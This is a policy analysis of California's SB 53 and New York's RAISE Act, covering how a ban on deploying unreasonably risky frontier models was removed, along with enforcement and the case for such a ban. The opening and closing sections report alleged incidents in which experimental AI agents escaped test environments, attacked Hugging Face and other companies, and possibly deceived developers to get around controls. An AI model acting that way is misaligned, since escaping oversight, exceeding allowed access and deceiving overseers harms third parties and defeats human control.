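A more serious incident had occurred in July, and SB 53 was poorly suited to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes it in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose allegations a court has yet to decide. Experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Bonta, the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

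*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a company generally doesn't have to report losing control of a model unless this causes a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Bonta could perhaps have argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but he would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

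The bill New York's legislature passed would have been more useful for reporting, because a model acting without a user's request could count as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, provided it showed an increased risk of critical harm. But the bill's ban on deployment would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was still testing these models when they escaped and the bill did not treat testing as deployment.

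California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office was also monitoring whether the wider industry was obeying California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reported that he was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

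The state sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News's *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions, testing dangerous models without proper containment or monitoring, and answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The subpoena complaint also matters for SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. But SB 53 requires no outside audit, and officials will struggle to verify much if a company can withhold its internal records.

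The law also lets employees who work on these risks report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, and it bars their employer from retaliating against them.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support part of the case. As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sued any company for the penalties in SB 53 itself.

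Nuisance law allows Bonta to argue that OpenAI's conduct was itself dangerous, regardless of what the company had written in its framework. He is also asking for an injunction. In these respects, the lawsuit resembles a case that New York's attorney general could have brought under the prohibition, although Bonta's concerns testing rather than a release.

Two days after the lawsuit, California Governor Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

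## How the governor's amendments removed the prohibition

Hochul's opening offer in December 2025 replaced almost the entire RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, which does not prohibit deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The offer did not try to narrow the prohibition or define "unreasonable". The sponsors won several changes over the next ten days, but they did not get the prohibition back.

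### Lobbying and the redline

After Newsom signed SB 53 in September, the RAISE Act's opponents could propose it as an alternative. AI companies and start-ups pressed for major changes to the RAISE Act and suggested that it follow the California law more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. The largest companies would have to comply with SB 53 from January 2026 anyway, so a New York copy would add little to their compliance costs. Gounardes said large technology firms had spent "millions" on lobbying, in his press release on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025).

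Bores was running for Congress when Hochul made her offer. That week, Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the AI industry, began running advertisements against him in his district, claiming that the RAISE Act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The advertisements put more pressure on Bores, who was urging Hochul to sign, than on Hochul.

Her offer took the form of a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill showing what she wanted to delete and insert. Axios reported that she sent it on a Tuesday, which fits December 9, the day the legislature delivered the bill. People who had seen the document said that she had crossed out the original text and inserted wording nearly identical to SB 53. A person familiar with the talks listed what the new version left out:

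- the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm
- the requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce that risk
- a duty to report security incidents
- requirements that would have applied to future foreign models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek

SB 53 requires some incident reports, so the item about security incidents probably refers to events like the theft of a model's weights. The passed bill could make such events reportable even if nobody was hurt. The foreign models presumably dropped out because SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue.

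Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that technology companies and other interested parties had "aggressively asserted" views that led the governor to soften the bill. The redline gave the companies what they had asked for, but that does not prove the lobbying was decisive, because a governor who only wanted New York and California to have the same rules could have chosen the same text.

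### The December negotiations

Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on the bill. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the talks seemed stuck at first because she treated the redline as her best offer and legislators could not accept such a weak version. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused, according to MultiState.

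That threat gave her most of the bargaining power. A veto would have left New York with no frontier AI law unless two-thirds of each house voted to override it, and the state's legislators very rarely override vetoes. The sponsors could still hope to add to SB 53, but they had little chance of restoring the bill they had passed.

On December 11, two days into the ten-day period, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, the ninth of her ten days. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the country's safety rules for frontier AI in practice while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones.

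The final agreement was closer to Hochul's offer than to the passed bill:

| | Passed bill | Hochul's offer | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No rule | No rule |
| Normal time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the safety plan describes | "Reasonable" protections and a detailed testing procedure | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
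| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, reportedly | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office to run the law | No | Apparently not | Yes |

The sponsors' clearest win was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under the amended act, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. Berman and Oberfield report that strong efforts to extend the deadline to as many as 15 days failed.

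The amended act took its list of reportable incidents from California's SB 53, so it normally doesn't require a report if someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt. New York officials will learn about incidents sooner than California officials, but the act covers fewer kinds of incident than the version the legislature passed in June.

The change to the safety plans was only a few words long. A developer could describe how it "approaches" the risk of biological weapons by writing a paragraph that says it takes the danger seriously. To describe in detail how it "handles" that risk, it should have to explain its tests, thresholds and safeguards. The attorney general could then hold the developer to that description, although the developer would still choose the thresholds.

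Gounardes told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Bores made the more modest claim that the deal had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Compared with SB 53, the deal had a faster normal deadline, higher penalties for repeated violations and a state office with wider powers. But SB 53 specifically protects employees who report dangers, and the amended act has no equivalent protection.

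The amendments also replaced the sponsors' test for which companies the law would cover with one based on revenue. City & State pointed out that AI developers can raise billions of dollars while earning almost nothing, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenue. MultiState considered the change less important because both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both may be right, since the largest American laboratories exceed either threshold and the difference matters mainly for a future competitor with low revenue. As under SB 53, that company would have only light duties, which the attorney general could not enforce with the act's fines.

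### Hochul's stated reason

In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She announced an agreement with the legislature to make "certain clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her list. Developers would publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria and report critical safety incidents to a new office within 72 hours. If someone unconnected with the developer had modified a model, the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report.

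Hochul presented the frameworks and the 72-hour reports as additions, although the passed bill already required a published safety protocol and reports within 72 hours. Her list of clarifications omitted the removal of the prohibition. Someone who read only that list would have expected the same law with more detail.

Her complaint about specificity fits the prohibition, which rested on the undefined word "unreasonable", and the duty to install "appropriate safeguards". But instead of removing the prohibition, the legislature could have listed factors for courts to consider or let the new office define an unreasonable risk by regulation. The amended act is more specific than the passed bill about which topics a company must write about, but it no longer sets any level of safety that a model must meet.

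The chapter amendment also seems to leave out one of the promised clarifications, as it contains no clause on incident reports about models that outsiders have modified. This probably makes little practical difference, since nothing in the amended act stops a developer from saying in a report that its information is incomplete.

### The second bill

Davis Polk said Hochul approved the bill on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes, but the bill she signed was still the June text, so law firms had to explain two versions of the law to clients. Davis Wright Tremaine's December alert combined the old definition of a large developer with the new, lower penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* cautioned that the governor's revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

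The Senate passed S8828 on January 28. According to *New York Senate Bill 8828* (BillSponsor, 2026), the Assembly passed it on March 11 in place of Bores's matching bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The bill reached Hochul on March 20, and she signed it a week later as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

Section 2 of the chapter amendment repeals Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained all of the passed bill's rules for developers, and adds a new Article 44-B. The new article is also called the RAISE Act, and its section 1421 still concerns transparency. Subdivision 2 of that section, which used to contain the prohibition, now requires a large frontier developer to review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

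### The release decision under each text

The differences that matter most on the day a company decides whether to release a model are these:

| | Passed bill | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the model's risk | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None in the statute |
| Safeguards | The developer must have "appropriate safeguards" | The developer must describe how it applies safeguards, and do what it described |
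| Review before release | Tests under the safety protocol | "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to others | Making the model available to a third party |
| Penalties for a bad decision | For creating an unreasonable risk | For breaking the developer's own framework |
| Court order to stop | Injunction or declaratory judgment | Not mentioned |

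Under the passed bill, a company's lawyer would have had to ask before a launch whether the model's remaining risk was unreasonable.

Under the amended act, as under SB 53, the lawyer only has to check that the company has followed its framework and that its transparency report is ready and accurate. If both are true, the managers can deploy the model, even if they privately think the safeguards are poor.

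The amended act requires a large frontier developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, in its transparency report. The summary might well alarm readers, but the developer doesn't have to label a model as dangerous. City & State wrote that the compromise would only require developers to give a warning as part of their safety plan, but the amended act doesn't quite require that.

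The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York law therefore limits how risky a release can be only if the developer has set such a limit in its framework.

The new definition of "deploy" in the New York State Assembly's text excludes a company's own use of a model, so a company that never offers a model to customers can use it to run its own business without publishing a transparency report. The definition also excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

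The law still partly regulates internal use. The framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight. As in California, a large frontier developer must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties only require plans and reports, whereas the prohibition would have applied to the use itself.

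The chapter amendment's opening findings repeat SB 53's line about developers "taking due care", but here too it is not a legal duty.

### The remaining bar on deployment

Section 1428 of the amended act forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless the developer has filed a current disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs.

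This bar covers more activities than the old one, because the passed bill did not stop a company from training a dangerous model. But it applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three people officials can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of at least 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

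Under the amended act, a company may release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as it files on time and pays its share, and its framework allows the release. Failing to file is a breach even if the company's only frontier model is harmless.

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A year's delay would cost $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The attorney general might be able to seek a larger penalty, because the statement is arguably a document that the act requires the company to "transmit". The section on fines refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act doesn't define. This looks like a drafting mistake, but the intended meaning is clear enough.

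Officials probably could not turn this filing rule into a safety check. The office decides what information the statement must contain, so it could perhaps ask for more than names and addresses. But section 1428 does not let it reject a complete statement because it considers a model unsafe. Approving models would be a very different power from keeping a register of companies, so the legislature would probably have had to grant it clearly.

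### How far the office's rules could go

The bill as passed gave no agency the power to write regulations. The amended act authorizes the new office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and contrasts it with SB 53, which gives no similar power to the California agency overseeing it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says New York's rules may create further differences between the two laws.

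The office could use this power to require more information. Section 1429 specifically mentions additional reporting or publication requirements, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send frameworks to the office. The office could probably also specify how much explanation counts as describing something "in detail". For example, a rule might require every large frontier developer to state the test result at which it would not release a model, and to explain why it chose that figure.

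A rule barring companies from releasing a model unless its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests would be much harder to defend. The office has the power to implement the article's provisions, but none of them limits how risky a released model may be. When an agency has the power to carry out a statute, New York courts generally don't let it use that power to make major policy choices that the legislature left out. A company challenging the rule could also point out that the legislature had enacted a limit on risk and then repealed it.

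Rules about the word "adequacy" fall between those examples. The framework must describe how a company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. The office might try to define adequate safeguards as those that reduce catastrophic risk to a reasonable level. The company would respond that the act requires it to review adequacy, not to achieve it. The company's position seems stronger, though a rule listing the questions that every review must address would have a good chance of surviving a challenge.

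### Could the attorney general still stop a release?

Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) shows that the passed bill's provision for injunctions was part of the General Business Law after Hochul signed the bill. The amended act mentions only monetary penalties, but its section 1424 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so the attorney general can still seek an injunction under other laws.

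Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in business, and treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated. A company might promise in its framework that an outside laboratory will finish testing every model before release, and then release one before the testing is done. The attorney general could argue that the release was illegal because it broke the framework, and ask the court to order the company to withdraw the model until the laboratory had finished.

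The company could reply that legislators had deliberately dropped injunctions from the RAISE Act and that the listed penalties were the only remedy. Section 1424 probably gives the attorney general the better argument. But the order would only hold the company to its own promise. If the company had followed a weak framework and honestly disclosed a serious danger, it would not have breached the RAISE Act, and a court would have no violation to stop.

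To act against a developer that released a dangerous model but was honest about it, the attorney general would need a law that restricts the release itself. One candidate is the FAIR Business Practices Act, a consumer protection law that took effect on February 17, 2026, according to the February issue of the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026). It extended the attorney general's powers under the General Business Law, including the power to seek injunctions, from deceptive practices to unfair and abusive ones.

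As LexBlog explains, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Injury to people who aren't the company's customers also counts, which would matter if a model helped someone make a weapon. A court applying this test would weigh a release's dangers against its benefits, much as it might have done under the removed ban to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

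The consumer law is still an imperfect fit. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing thousands of people might be an unreasonable risk, but a company could fairly deny that its model was "likely" to injure anyone. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026), the agreement behind the law calls for interpreting its terms consistently with federal law. That could help the attorney general, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a significant risk of concrete harm as a substantial injury. A court might still hesitate to use a consumer law against the deployment of a risky model after the legislature had removed the RAISE Act's own ban.

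By coincidence, Hochul signed the final changes to the consumer law on March 27, 2026, the same day she signed the RAISE Act's chapter amendment. New York's attorney general could obtain an injunction against a dangerous model only by persuading a court to apply general business law in a new way.

### Was the prohibition in force for eight days?

The passed bill was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. The legislature passed the chapter amendment in time for her to sign it before that date, but it reached her a day too late. Going by the dates alone, the prohibition was in force for eight days, until she signed the amendment.

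The state's website supports this reading. The New York State Senate's *Severability* (2025), an entry from the old article published on December 26, carries the note "Effective March 19, 2026". A copy of another section in Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026) has the same note. Berman and Oberfield also wrote in December that the law would be enforceable 90 days after the signing. Around the same time, Davis Wright Tremaine gave January 1, 2027 as the apparent effective date, which was the date in the agreement but not in the signed bill.

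Section 3 of the chapter amendment replaces the ninety-day rule in the 2025 law with an effective date of January 1, 2027. Section 5 makes that change effective immediately, but delays the repeal of the old article until "the same date" as the 2025 law takes effect. This would have worked if Hochul had signed the amendment before March 19. The old article would not have taken effect before January 1, 2027, and the repeal would have removed it on that day.

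Hochul's later signature makes the words harder to apply. Section 3 could be read as changing the effective date as if it had always been January 1, 2027, so that the prohibition was never in force. But courts usually expect clear wording before they apply a law retroactively. New York's legislature often provides this by saying that a law "shall be deemed" to have been in effect since an earlier date, and the chapter amendment has no such sentence. "Immediately" most naturally means March 27, when Hochul signed.

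State officials evidently read the new article as taking effect on January 1, 2027, the date marked in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). One could also argue that the 2025 law had already taken effect on March 19, so the repeal and the new article should take effect on that date too. Companies would then have had to follow the amended act from the spring of 2026.

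Other records are less helpful. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives March 19 as the date the law took effect, "with a grace period". But it describes the duties in the amended act, which Hochul had not yet signed, and neither statute provides for a grace period. The March issue of the Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* lists three laws for March 19 and leaves out the RAISE Act, but it covers only eleven laws in total, so the omission is weak evidence that the act didn't take effect that day.

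Judging by the dates, the prohibition probably took effect on March 19 and stopped applying on March 27, when the chapter amendment postponed the old article. No court appears to have decided the question.

The eight days could still matter in theory, because Section 93 of New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a statute's repeal. If a large developer had created an unreasonable risk of critical harm by deploying a model during those days, the attorney general could argue that the company still owed a penalty. Because the passed bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, she might also make this argument about models released earlier but still in use. She doesn't appear to have brought such a case, and a judge would probably be reluctant to fine a company under a rule that the governor and the legislature had already agreed to abolish.

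### Preparing for January 2027

The new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade. Under the bill the legislature passed, safety protocols and incident reports would have gone to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. DIGIT will now receive the incident reports and may pass them on to the attorney general.

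On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became the office's deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General Letitia James joined Hochul at the news conference. By then, several developers' AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and executives of major AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown.

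Hochul also raised the possibility of safeguards such as a "kill switch", a way to shut an AI system down. DIGIT could study the idea and perhaps require companies to report whether they have one. It would probably need a new law to make every company install one, for the same reason that it couldn't easily set a limit on risk.

A White House official responded that conflicting state laws would weaken American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in the spring that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge. Replacing the bill the legislature passed with a version of SB 53 reduced the conflict between the two states' rules but did not remove the risk of a federal challenge.

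DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General James announced an enforcement team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and James was still hiring staff for it. The unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals.

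In September, James's office had also publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Such reports could be valuable because the amended act gives officials no general right to inspect a company's test results. An employee might reveal that a company had skipped a test its framework required, which would give ASSET a case. If the employee revealed only that the company had released a dangerous model while following its framework, ASSET would have to rely on other laws.

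Starting in January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act. It could use one of these reports to propose the limit on risk that it probably has no power to impose itself.

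## The case for a legal bar on unsafe deployment

The sponsors mostly talked about safety plans and incident reports, so the case for the ban is scattered across interviews, letters and press releases. The most detailed defense comes from Bores's May 2025 interview in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He was discussing an early draft that still required outside audits, but its ban had the same wording as the one in the bill that passed. The host, Nathan Labenz, liked the bill but looked for weaknesses in it.

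Bores told Tech Brew that his supporters included two of the "godfathers of AI", a nickname for pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as many academics, some venture capital firms and some New York start-ups (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, 2025).

### A company that admits the danger

A company may still expect to profit from releasing a model after finding that it could help someone cause mass casualties, and a disclosure law such as SB 53 lets the company release it if it reports the danger honestly. The warning does little for the possible victims, who may never use the model and can't protect themselves by choosing another one. If those premises are right, a law has to restrict the release itself to keep the model off the market.

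If a developer's own tests show a massive risk of critical harm, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution, "you shouldn't be releasing that model". He compared a developer that releases one anyway to tobacco firms that knew cigarettes caused cancer, denied it and did nothing to make them safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint about SB 53, which does not itself require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already in use.

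The tobacco example supports disclosure at least as well as it supports a ban. The companies in Bores's account lied about what they knew, and a rule against false statements would cover that. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes a report on frontier AI, commissioned by Newsom, that also used tobacco to show that transparency alone is insufficient, but the remedy in that passage was independent verification of companies' claims.

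A skeptic could also doubt that any company would risk ruinous lawsuits and publicity by knowingly releasing a model likely to kill hundreds of people. Bores partly agreed, and didn't expect the bill to change companies' behavior, because he thought the leaders of every company would be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths. But he worried that competition would weaken their good intentions, and that a company two months behind in the race to build artificial general intelligence might skip a planned test.

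That is a good reason to expect careless testing, but weaker evidence that a company would release a model it knew was catastrophically dangerous. The hard cases would probably be ones where a company under pressure read ambiguous test results too generously. The ban would have covered those cases too, because it depended on the actual risk, whatever the company believed.

More than 100 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Their letter of December 12, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), is one of the few appeals that mentioned the ban. They wrote that a company that discovered a catastrophic failure would be required "not to release that system until the issue is fixed". One of their examples was a model that encourages self-harm in minors, which the bill would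 rarely, if ever, have covered because it defined critical harm narrowly.

### Rewarding weak plans

SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to promise little. Supporters concluded that the law also needed a standard that companies couldn't write for themselves.

Bores acknowledged that his bill largely let companies "grade their own homework". He named two checks on this, an outside audit and the requirement to be reasonable. He said a plan announcing that the company didn't care about safety would fail the reasonableness requirement. The legislature dropped the audit in June 2025, and the chapter amendment later removed the reasonableness requirement.

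Labenz suggested a compromise: the law would require a plan but do less to enforce what was reasonable. Bores replied that a company could then submit a single sentence saying it was building artificial general intelligence, so the law had to set some standards for the plan. This reply justifies a minimum standard for plans, but not a ban on unsafe releases. The legislature could have dropped the ban and kept the rule that a plan must describe "reasonable" protections. The ban was needed mainly for cases where a company followed a reasonable plan but its model was still too dangerous.

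Defenders of company-written plans can answer that a company that publishes a weak plan will suffer for it, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare it with competitors' plans. They can add that nobody yet knows the best way to test these models, so an outside standard might lock in bad methods. Bores said that what a company should do would change within six months or a year, which was partly why he preferred a reasonableness standard to a list of required tests.

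Later events weaken the case for relying on publicity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in mid-2026, argued that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no external standard had prevented this. The group advocates regulation, and a company can have good reasons to drop a commitment as it learns more. But these companies publish their frameworks, and the prospect of criticism evidently did not stop them.

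The sponsors weakened this argument by the way they promoted the bill. According to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), Bores told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", meaning promises that developers had already made. A law that did only that would barely have restricted a company that had made few promises, whereas the ban applied regardless of what a company had promised.

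### Cars, weapons and AI models

"Would we let automakers sell a car with no brakes?" Gounardes asked, according to TechRepublic. The argument behind the question is that governments set minimum safety standards for other products that can kill people, and frontier models may be able to kill people too. AI companies should therefore meet a minimum standard, unless their product differs in some way that matters. The parents' letter similarly argued that the bill required only "a basic duty of care".

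*NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), by the technology trade association NetChoice, drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. It argued that blame should fall on the person who misuses a technology, since nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor. NetChoice also considered "unreasonable risk" too vague for a product with virtually infinite uses.

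The speeding example works only if there is a driver, and when a model commits a crime with no meaningful human involvement, there may be no misuser to blame. For misuse by people, the passed bill already went some way toward NetChoice's position by placing extra conditions on harm inflicted by others. Bores also said that a developer wouldn't be liable if its model gave only an overview of building a nuclear weapon that anyone could find on Google.

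Cars may still be the wrong comparison for deliberate misuse. When Labenz asked about open models, which anyone can download, Bores offered a better comparison, to weapons. Bores asked whether people believed in any restrictions on weapons, and whether everyone should be able to produce powerful bioweapons. Governments restrict the sale of some goods because of what a buyer might do with them. Someone who accepts such restrictions on nerve agents would have to explain why a model that helps people make them should be exempt.

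A more awkward difference is that an inspector can measure a car's stopping distance, while AI has no agreed test for an unreasonable risk. The sponsors answered that developers had already accepted similar safeguards elsewhere. In August 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. In a joint statement, the sponsors called the claim that companies couldn't follow such rules "always a lie" (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*). The companies' decision suggests that they could accept safety plans and testing, but it is much weaker evidence about the ban, which the statement didn't mention.

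### Acting before anyone is hurt

A court order that keeps an unsafe model off the market is worth more than a fine afterwards, because it could prevent a critical harm that a fine can't undo. The bill's highest penalty, $30 million, was also only 3% of the smallest financial loss that counted as a critical harm.

Bores made a similar distinction during the Assembly debate. Assemblyman Blumencranz asked about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, which would fall below the bill's threshold. Bores answered that existing law already dealt with liability after the fact, and that his bill covered extreme cases developers had to plan against. In *rtfb the raise act*, Mowshowitz also valued the attorney general's ability to act against a company with inadequate precautions even if nobody had yet been hurt.

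An order based on a mistaken prediction would deprive people of a useful product. The Reason Foundation objected that the attorney general's discretion and the demand for rapid compliance would together make it hard for legislators and their constituents to influence safety standards as they developed. Supporters could reply that a judge would make the decision, and that the legislature could change the law if it disliked the results. Bores told Tech Brew that New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27.

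Timing is a bigger problem for this argument. The attorney general would have received a copy of the developer's safety protocol before deployment, but the bill didn't require the developer to announce a release date or send in its test results. Officials might have learned how dangerous a model was only after its launch. A court could still have ordered the developer to switch off a model running on its own servers, but if the developer had published the weights, the order would have come too late for copies people had already downloaded.

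Labenz predicted that by 2026 Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, might have trained a model that it couldn't responsibly publish, because anyone who downloaded it could remove its safeguards. Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike, and left each developer to decide which abilities were too dangerous to make public. For open models, the ban would therefore have worked mainly by giving the developer's own lawyers a reason to object before the release.

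### Supporters who wanted more

The ban did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model or to show anyone that it was safe. Some of the bill's supporters thought this left too much up to the companies.

Mowshowitz strongly supported the bill but called it "insufficient on its own". He thought it was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs on developers, and he pointed out that the fines wouldn't grow with the damage. But he didn't ask for prior approval in his review.

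Bores described the bill as a floor and told Tech Brew he would consider it a failure if it were still the only standard in five or ten years. He designed it to avoid another fight like the one over SB 1047. By his estimate, he accepted about 95% of the public criticisms of that bill. He then sent two successive drafts of his own bill to five or six major AI laboratories for comment before introducing it.

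The audit in the June 3 print was the closest the bill came to making a developer prove anything to an outsider. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the auditor would have assessed compliance with all of section 1421, including the ban, with access to unredacted documents. The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, including any violations, though it could redact some information. But the audit was annual, so a dangerous model might have been on the market for months before the auditor examined the decision to release it.

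In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised New York's ban as a way to take action against companies that failed to protect the public. In 2026, the group proposed that Congress create a much stronger system. Developers would have to test each frontier model before it reached the public and put adequate safeguards in place if it had dangerous abilities. The government would set the standards, and independent assessors would check that developers met them. The government would do the assessments at first because no private market for them existed yet. The government would also have a defined procedure for prohibiting or pausing a deployment.

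Americans for Responsible Innovation said the federal government was already blocking model releases, even without rules on unsafe deployment. According to the group, in June 2026 the Trump administration kept Anthropic from freely deploying its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group called this a de facto licensing scheme.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also commented on a federal bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that would let the government halt a deployment. The group welcomed that power but warned against leaving the initial decision to laboratories with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems". The same criticism applies to New York's ban. But requiring approval before deployment would mean the state needs experts able to evaluate the models, and it would delay harmless models too.

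### Accepting a law without the ban

Both sponsors presented the December compromise as a victory. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). He also said the law "raised the floor" and laid a foundation for further legislation, in a statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In a press release on the New York State Senate website, Gounardes pointed to New York's additions to California's rules, including wider access to incident reports and an office paid for by fees on developers.

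The claim about the ceiling is correct for reporting, penalties and oversight, but wrong for the release of dangerous models, where New York went no further than California. How much the sponsors gave up depends on which of their descriptions of the bill one accepts. Bores had told Tech Brew that the bill amounted to "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it". The compromise kept that requirement but dropped the reasonableness standard, which he had described in May as a check on companies grading their own homework.

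The Tech Oversight Project also accepted the deal. About a week after the group published the parents' letter urging Hochul to sign the original text, its executive director, Sacha Haworth, called the signing "a key victory" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was more reserved. Its director for state engagement, Travis Hall, told Andrews that legislators should see the New York and California laws as "the starting point, not the finish line".

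By September 2026 the sponsors were asking AI companies to go further voluntarily. In an open letter, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, had sponsored a frontier AI law in his state. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined the appeal, which came after new details emerged about the attack on Hugging Face. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* described the aim as slowing development of more powerful models until safety research caught up.

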